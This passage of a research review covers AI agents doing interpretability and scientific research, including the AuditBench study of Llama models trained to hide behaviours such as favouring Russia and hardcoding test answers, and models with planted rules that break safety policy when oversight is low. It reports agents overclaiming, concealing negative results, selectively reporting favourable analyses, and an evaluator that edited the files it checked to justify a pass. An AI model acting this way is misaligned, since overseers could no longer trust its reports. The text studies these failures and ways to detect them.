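Most failures came in validation. On a sample of 17 components, the hypotheses from the three strongest models nearly always followed from their observations, but the plans often tested only part of the hypothesis. In the "x" model, HyVE claimed that an attention head attends mainly to positions containing "x" and computes the fraction from them. It planned to replace the head's output with an average and check whether this disrupted the fraction. That would happen with any head that computes the fraction, regardless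 of where it attends. The head in fact attends equally to all positions so far and averages the MLP's signal, as its attention weights would have shown. The plan scores are uncertain because the two human raters agreed only weakly on them.

GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but almost half of its code failed. Common errors included wrong tensor shapes and misuse of the helper functions. HyVE makes the agent give a verdict even after five failed attempts and instructs it to prefer "refute" if the evidence is ambiguous, so a bug can eliminate a correct hypothesis. If all three hypotheses fail, HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation, but the prompt for the next stage lists it under the heading "validated hypotheses".

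Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components of Llama-3-8B that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers. They deliberately included components that look important through the logit lens but hardly matter. For example, when they applied the lens to the last MLP's output, the right answer was among the top five tokens for 57% of prompts, but zeroing that output only reduced accuracy from 100% to 99%. Human raters judged eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct, compared with six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini often took a lens reading as evidence of a cause, even though it had to run interventions, as the other agents did. The standard prompt may have encouraged this, since it describes the listed components as causally relevant.

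Claude handled one of the harder cases well. It first guessed that a head was the main route for the third number, but removing the head had no effect. Many human researchers would have stopped there. Claude then hypothesised that the head was a backup, removed it together with two stronger heads, and saw accuracy fall further.

### AuditBench: why a good tool may not help an agent

Unlike HyVE's agent, which knows which components to study, an auditor often doesn't know what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which makes 56 models in total.

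The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one other tool or set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if at least one was right. The test therefore measures how well the investigator generates the right hypothesis more than how well it confirms it.

| Addition to ordinary chat | Success |
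|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling (the model writes the user's messages) | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling (the reply has to begin with given words) | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion makes the model continue raw text outside the chat format, which can reveal things it hides when answering as an assistant. In the plain version, the agent writes each opening itself. In the scaffolded version, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied openings and the agent receives all the completions. Success reached 86.6% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training,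 no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The overall success rate of 58.0% therefore depends on the mix of models in the benchmark.

Tools that read or alter activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. In one successful case, the agent had to discover that a model was sceptical of AI regulation. It did so in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder added. The autoencoder's features pointed to AI governance, and the agent then asked about specific policies.

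Some tools gave useful evidence when tested alone but didn't improve the agent's results. One reason, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, is that agents often don't use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. When agents used prefilling, they often made the model begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway.

Agents also follow misleading evidence. Honesty steering shows the agent a normal reply and a steered one, and the steered reply often contains a false confession of misalignment, which agents then spend their time investigating. Sheshadri and colleagues had set the steering strength by how well it drew out confessions of the true behaviour, without penalising false ones. Steering a model with no hidden behaviour would have shown how often false confessions occur, but the agent had no such model. The Petri results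 also distracted agents. Agents that read them questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents that read them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

Finally, agents may see the right evidence without forming the right hypothesis. When agents investigated a model that fakes solutions by hardcoding the answers to test cases, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the hardcoding. The connection is much easier to see if you already know the answer, so a tool looks more useful to its developers than it is to an agent.

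Part of the gap may come from the standalone tool tests, in which the sparse autoencoder analysed only one question, "What is your goal?", whereas the agent received results for 50 prompts. Haiku is also a small model, and a stronger investigator might use the same tools better.

### Activation readers and a causal question

More skill doesn't help if the tool measures the wrong quantity. In the prompt-editing experiments described earlier, which Karvonen and colleagues ran with a pipeline called CHIVE, activation readers didn't help a second model, the predictor, to judge which edits would change a behaviour. The predictor could make up to five calls to one tool for each edit. These are the AUROCs on 1,294 questions about Gemma-3-27B:

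| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

Two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

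The natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link for three of the 479 effective edits, the 0.6% mentioned earlier. Of all the individual descriptions the predictor read, 0.02% stated the link. Vaguer clues were common, but most repeated what the transcript already showed. The descriptions still influenced the predictor, mostly by making it more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on effective edits and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect. This may be because the predictor treated the lack of a stated cause as evidence that there was none.

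In one case, Gemma had to call a tool for a streaming site, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default value for a different tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had recalled a well-known name and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had identified the default as the source of "xqc". In another case, the descriptions helped by showing that Gemma was repeating a memorised explanation of some code regardless of context.

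Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching, the methods best suited to causal questions, from their test. They had good reason to, because the correct answers came from editing the prompt and rerunning the model, and a predictor that could intervene would come close to performing the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result therefore applies only to tools that read activations, and doesn't show that interpretability tools in general are useless for explaining behaviour. Nobody knows how well even a perfect predictor could do without interventions, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the model. A future test could include interventions by giving every agent the same number of model runs, then comparing agents that use them for steering with agents that use them to try prompt edits other than the one being predicted.

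Gradient attribution might do better than activation readers even without interventions, since a gradient measures how the output responds to the input. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* on 720 small models with planted decision rules, such as violating a safety policy only if logging is off and oversight is low. An agent saw a model's decisions on ten inputs, along with one interpretability method's output on those inputs, and had to predict the model's decisions on other inputs. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, gradient methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. According to Zhong and colleagues, gradient scores reflected which input fields affected the decision, while the other methods' outputs mostly reflected each field's identity and value.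 When the models explained their rules truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any of these methods.

Karvonen and colleagues also question whether activation readers are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which many researchers would say is their purpose. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped to explain a behaviour, including the English prompts that got Russian replies. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. In at least 60% of attempts, the published explanation was among the model's first three guesses. However, they wrote the descriptions knowing the answers, which may have made guessing easier, and four cases are too few to show that activation readers never suggest anything new. Still, before using a reader to explain a specific behaviour, an agent could list its own guesses, then check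 whether the reader adds to them.

### Agents that choose their own method

Khan and colleagues came closest to observing an agent choose its methods freely when they gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, 31 of their circuits without HyVE's workflow. It ran a causal intervention on 15 circuits, relied only on observation for 12, and for the other four worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. It identified the task 76.7% of the time, the same rate as HyVE with the same underlying model, so grading only that answer would not have revealed the missing experiments. Its explanations of individual components were worse than HyVE's.

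Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* proposes a system that would give an agent much more responsibility. If a doctor told a diagnostic model that its assumption about iron deficiency doesn't apply to a certain group of patients, the agent would turn this into a hypothesis about the model's internals and find the components responsible. It would then try several editing methods in parallel, choose the one that fixes the error with the fewest side effects, and change the model permanently. This is a research agenda, and nobody has built the full system.

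Barez would judge an explanation partly by whether a correction based on it works. A working correction is only weak evidence for the explanation, because Hase and colleagues found that an edit can succeed in a layer that causal tracing doesn't point to. The agent would also need fresh cases for its final check, since the best of several methods on one benchmark may have scored best by luck.

No published work seems to have tested whether agents can choose a suitable method for a stated question. AuditBench compares agents that have different tools, and HyVE prescribes the order of work. In *Pando* and the CHIVE experiments, the researchers assign the tool.

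Such a test could use InterpBench models, whose circuits are known, and give the agent several questions about the same component. One might be whether a linear classifier can recover the number of "x" tokens from the component's output, and another whether later layers use that number. The agent would have probes, lenses, attribution and patching available for both, and would have to commit to a method and a control before seeing any results. Including both kinds of question matters because an agent that always chooses patching would look competent if every question were causal. Some questions should also be impossible to answer with the tools provided, such as whether the component will behave the same way on a kind of input that the agent can't generate, and the agent should report that these remain open.

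## Validity errors in agents' research and who catches them

Researchers usually test an interpretability agent by giving it a problem that people have already solved and checking whether it reaches the same answer. Agreement is weak evidence that the agent's experiments supported its answer, because its language model may have memorized the published result or guessed correctly. The published answer can also be wrong, in which case a correct answer lowers the agent's score.

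### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent the components of six circuits that people had already explained. Two were for the indirect-object task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and studied one component at a time. It could read attention patterns, apply the logit lens and patch activations between prompts it wrote, and it made about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then matched the agent's explanation of each component to one of the roles in the circuit's original paper.

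The agent did about as well as the one-shot system described earlier, which can't run its own experiments. Both often agreed with the published roles, but neither consistently. Being able to design experiments therefore brought no measurable benefit, though the measure may be too crude to show one. In the circuit that compares years, for example, all four MLPs have one role and all eight attention heads have the other, so a system could sort them correctly without running an experiment.

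A judge that only looks for the closest published role also ignores the agent's reasoning, so it has no reason to penalise a bad inference. In one run the agent studied head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers, and correctly concluded that the head attends to the recipient's name and promotes it. But it also concluded that the head encodes position and not the name's identity, because patching the head didn't transfer a name from one prompt to another. Two other name movers were still copying the original name, so patching this head alone would probably not transfer a name whatever the head encodes.

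The instructions themselves were wrong to tell the agent that a component is "NECESSARY for optimal performance" if patching it lowers the probability of the right answer. A patch supports that claim only for the prompt and replacement value tested, so an agent that follows the instructions will repeatedly overstate its results.

### Memory or evidence?

Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude to describe the indirect-object circuit without running any experiments. It listed nearly all of the circuit's heads in GPT-2 small with their roles, plus a few that aren't part of it. Claude showed little sign of this knowledge in its experimental runs, where it never mentioned recognising the task and mostly described the heads in its own words. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude said it didn't know the published findings, but it guessed an algorithm similar to the published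 one from a single example prompt.

To find out whether memory was producing the answers, the researchers mixed the real experimental results with a scrambled copy,

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real}+\alpha\cdot\text{scrambled},$$

and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Accuracy on the indirect-object circuit fell substantially only when $\alpha$ was above 0.7. If Claude had relied on memory alone, accuracy would have stayed the same even at $\alpha=1$, so the experiments did matter.

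The stable accuracy up to $\alpha=0.7$ is harder to interpret, because Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or the pattern may still have been visible. If a head puts 90% of its attention on the right name, that name still gets at least 27% on every prompt at $\alpha=0.7$. Comparing ten prompts would then reveal the pattern if the scrambled part falls on different tokens each time.

Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. This makes the label doubtful as a general description. The check is weaker evidence against the label on the indirect-object task, for which the earlier researchers had chosen it, because the head may behave differently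 on those sentences. Several heads in the box-tracking circuit also didn't fit their published roles. An automatic comparison with the literature would count all these mismatches as the agent's mistakes.

### Faulty code and unsupported conclusions

An execution fault means the code didn't carry out the analysis described, for example because a file is missing or a metric skips part of the data. Running the code is usually enough to find it, but a validity error can remain even when the code runs perfectly.

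Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, looked for both in mechanistic interpretability. Their system, MechEvalAgent, reads a study's plan, code and report, reruns the code and tries the findings on new inputs or another model. They tested it on 30 research outputs: an agent's ten replications and ten studies of open questions, and ten code repositories by human researchers. Three of the paper's authors assessed the outputs with the same checklist, one person per output. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 more.

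| Study | Problem | Type | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, acronyms | The circuit's score of 0.66 came from the first 20 examples only; the full data gave 0.72 | Execution fault | MechEvalAgent |
| Human, erasing concepts | Code for two reported experiments was missing | Execution fault | Both |
| Agent, indirect objects | The circuit kept −4.2% of the logit difference, but the report said this "strongly supports" the hypothesis | Validity error | Both |
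| Agent, unanswerable questions | Ablating the "important" circuit had 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components | Validity error | MechEvalAgent; the human assessor only called the justification insufficient |
| Agent, multilingual instructions | A figure presented as support for a neuron's general role came from a single translation task | Validity error | Human assessor |

The indirect-object result is especially bad. A score of −4.2% means that the proposed circuit gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one, whereas the published circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent wrote the conclusion it remembered from the literature.

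The figure of 51 extra failures needs some caution. MechEvalAgent assessed each output three times and counted a single failing verdict as a failure. Much of its disagreement with the human assessors was about repeated code, which is inefficient but doesn't make a conclusion wrong. The per-project averages in an appendix add up to about 137 extra issues, with no explanation of the difference. Because only one person assessed each output, the study can't show how often two experts would have agreed.

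No checklist item directly covers whether the method could support the kind of claim made. Suppose an agent trains a probe for a property, reports its accuracy correctly and writes that the model uses the property. The code would run, and the accuracy would probably replicate on new inputs. MechEvalAgent checks whether the report justifies its conclusions, so it might catch the unsupported claim, but it could also pass the study.

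### Similar errors in other sciences

The larger studies of agents' errors come from outside interpretability, so they can't show how common the errors are within it. But some used data with a known answer, which makes unsupported conclusions easier to identify.

In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) asked agents to find a way to distinguish muons from electrons by when their light reaches a simulated detector. Three of the five agents with open-ended instructions computed the share of light that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's time range. At 10 metres, this share was higher for electrons (0.92) than for muons (0.69), and the agents attributed this to a sharper leading edge in the electrons' light.

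Their data contradicted this explanation. In the first nanosecond, 37% of a muon's light arrived, compared with 17% of an electron's. An electron event registered about eight times as many photons, and a few late photons stretched its time range, so most of the others fell in the first quarter of that range. At 25 metres the difference disappeared. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with Gemini models, across all conditions, Eulig found agents defending explanations that their data contradicted or didn't cover. Eulig alone classified the runs, and the samples are too small to give a rate.

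Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether agents' answers to single-cell biology questions depend on the data. They took 18 multiple-choice questions and edited the data files to either remove the evidence for the correct answer or make it point to a different option. They counted an answer as grounded in evidence only if it was correct on the original data, changed or came with a warning when the evidence was missing, and switched when the evidence was reversed. Agents running on Claude models were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without any, but only 41% of their answers were grounded in evidence.

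In one run, the researchers deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noticed it was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left". The multiple-choice format encourages this, but it doesn't explain why agents switched answers in only 61% of runs when the data favoured another option. A biologist might also distrust data that contradict established knowledge, but in most runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could analyse the data, but their prior knowledge had apparently been overriding the results.

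Agents can also reach opposite conclusions without any obviously faulty step. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents identical data and one of two opposing beliefs, for instance about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, but didn't tell them to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. Agents with a pro-immigration belief more often measured new arrivals, which tended to give positive estimates, and less often measured the total number of immigrants, which tended to give negative ones. They then chose a final result that suited the belief. The gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real effect.

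An interpretability agent has similar freedom, since the faithfulness score of a single circuit can range from below 0% to above 100% depending on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. Agents vary in how much they exploit such freedom. In economics, *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) asked four agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no real effects. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was almost twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. On other data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but still selected its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

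*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026), a study led by the company Prentis AI, covered 800 runs in seven sciences. A judge model read the complete records and labelled the failures. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent found a critical flaw in its own work but reported the conclusion unchanged. In 78.1%, it overclaimed and concealed negative results. Engineering problems accounted for only 7.9% of the labels, whereas 60% of MechEvalAgent's checks on code quality failed. The two figures differ partly because MechEvalAgent checks code block by block, and so counts early errors that research agents often fix in a later block.

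The 82.5% figure is less certain than it looks because it depends on a label that requires a judgement about the agent's reasoning, and Fei and colleagues treat such labels as less reliable. They also tested the judge on the same 50 runs they had used to refine the categories.

### Agents that dropped attractive claims

Two case studies of AI research from summer 2026 give a different picture of agents' honesty. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. One paper was about language models' personas, and the other about detecting when a model for tables receives an unfamiliar kind of data.

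The first agent planned to claim that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviours, but dropped the claim when an early test showed no effect. It later compared its approach with a rival method that had the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The second agent abandoned each of its initial hypotheses after failed experiments and settled on a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no evidence that either agent had hidden or misrepresented results to make a conclusion more compelling.

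A negative conclusion can also be a validity error. The second agent tested a few signals computed from the model's internals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The error resembles treating one failed probe as proof that the activations don't contain a property. An AI reviewer had already objected that six hand-designed statistics couldn't support that conclusion, but its reviews listed serious flaws among many minor ones. The agents responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither fundamentally changed its approach. The original authors, who knew that an AI had written both papers, rejected them.

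These results are hard to reconcile with the high rate of concealment that Fei and colleagues report, especially because both studies used Claude Opus 4.8. The definitions differ, since an agent can bury a negative result in a report without misrepresenting any experiment. The agents in the case studies also had days to work, many rounds of AI review and a conference's criteria to meet. The case studies show that an agent can give up an attractive claim, but two projects are too few to tell how often this happens.

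### Would experts catch these errors?

Whether experts catch these errors depends largely on what they get to see. Miao and colleagues gave reviewers a short summary of each final analysis and asked whether it contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 analyses (86%). A majority of three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics passed 31 of 40 (78%), although they often disagreed and individually passed 69% on average. Many of the analyses were defensible when considered alone, and the summaries didn't mention the 99 other models that each agent had tried, so these results don't show that the experts were careless.

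Even a complete record of one run may not show whether an agent's answer depends on the evidence. Zhang and Li point out that two agents could behave identically on the original data while only one of them would change its answer if the evidence changed. They also had AI judges grade runs on edited data, giving the judges a condensed record of the analysis and the original answer key. When the evidence pointed to a new answer, a run that followed it outscored one that didn't in only about 12% of comparisons. Telling the judges to grade whether the answer followed from the data raised this above 70%.

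The human assessors in MechEvalAgent's test spent an average of 2.2 hours on each output and still missed problems such as the circuit score based on 20 examples. The earlier survey of published claims suggests that experts also make validity errors. No published study seems to have given interpretability experts agents' reports, some with known validity errors, and measured how many of the errors they catch.

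AI reviewers can't yet replace expert judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so even the 60% is only two standard errors above chance. Judging proposals is also a different task from finding errors in finished experiments, so these results are indirect evidence of how well models would do at that.

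### Checks that don't rely on a reviewer's judgement

Researchers can test agents on models with known circuits or planted behaviours, like those used to test HyVE and AuditBench. The correct answers are known, and agents can't have read them in a paper as long as researchers keep making new models. An agent can still guess, so its score needs to be compared with a baseline for guessing. An agent that succeeds on models with clean circuits may also fail on ordinary models.

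Researchers could also make memorized head numbers useless on an ordinary model by renumbering the attention heads within each layer. Heads in the same layer add their outputs together, so this doesn't change what the network computes. If head 9.9 in GPT-2 small became head 9.3, an agent that relied on the published list would assign the name-mover role to the wrong head, while one that relied on its experiments would be unaffected. This is similar to replacing gene names with codes. Renumbering wouldn't stop an agent from guessing the general algorithm. To detect that, researchers could train two models to do the same task in different ways and check whether the agent's explanations differ.

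Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. They swap the weights of two attention heads and measure how much the model's predictions change, since heads with the same role should be interchangeable. They score a grouping from −1 to 1 by how much less the predictions change for swaps within a group than for swaps between groups. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, random groups scored −0.28, the published groups 0.21 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. But for a task about coloured objects, even the published groups scored only 0.02. The check tests only the grouping, so a group can score well even if its description is wrong.

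Rerunning the code is the most direct way to find execution faults. When Bai and colleagues removed MechEvalAgent's ability to run code, its agreement with human assessors fell from above 80% to about 45%. The evaluator needs supervision too, because early versions sometimes edited the files they were checking to justify a pass. Rerunning doesn't help with a false explanation, because running the muon analysis again would reproduce the same 0.92 and 0.69.

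To detect selective reporting, researchers can rerun the whole agent. Gunsilius and colleagues give it many subsamples of the data with the same instructions and record how often it chooses the same analysis $q$. If the original p-value was $p$, and $p_q$ is the p-value of analysis $q$ on a subsample, they estimate

$$\lambda=\frac{\Pr(\text{agent reports }q\mid p_q\le p)}{\Pr(\text{agent reports }q)}.$$

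When $\lambda = 1$, a favourable result makes no difference to the agent's choice of what to report. If there is no real effect, Bayes' rule gives $\lambda p$ as the probability of a p-value of $p$ or less, given that the agent reports $q$. With $p=0.03$ and $\lambda=2$, the corrected value is 0.06, which is no longer significant at the usual threshold. In simulations, the method brought the false positive rate close to the intended 5%. It requires many runs, and nobody can adjust the instructions after seeing the data. It also corrects only for selection, so a corrected test of a probe still cannot show whether the model uses the property.

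Miao and colleagues compare the reported result $t$ with the results $T$ of many other analyses that passed review:

$$m=2\min\{\Pr(T\le t),\ \Pr(T\ge t)\}.$$

A small $m$ means few reasonable analyses give such an extreme result. By this measure, 13.5% of the human teams' reported analyses on immigration were in the most extreme 5%. For a circuit, the alternative analyses could use different ablation methods, metrics and token positions. But an unusual result isn't necessarily wrong. If most agents ablate heads when the hypothesis is about connections, the one valid test may be the outlier.

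Adversarial experiments are better suited to catching false explanations. Eulig suggests using an agent's explanation to make a prediction about a setting the agent didn't use as evidence. This check flagged four of the seven bad explanations in the physics study, and recalculating a measure already known to work flagged the other three. Eulig designed both checks after identifying these cases, so they still need testing on new cases.

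In interpretability, a second agent could search for prompts or sets of components on which an explanation makes a wrong prediction. Wang and colleagues ran a simple, automatic version of this search on their indirect-object circuit and found subsets of heads that the circuit couldn't account for. The second agent wouldn't need good judgement about research, because anyone could confirm a counterexample by rerunning the model on it. If the agent finds none, the explanation may still be wrong in a way that its search didn't cover.
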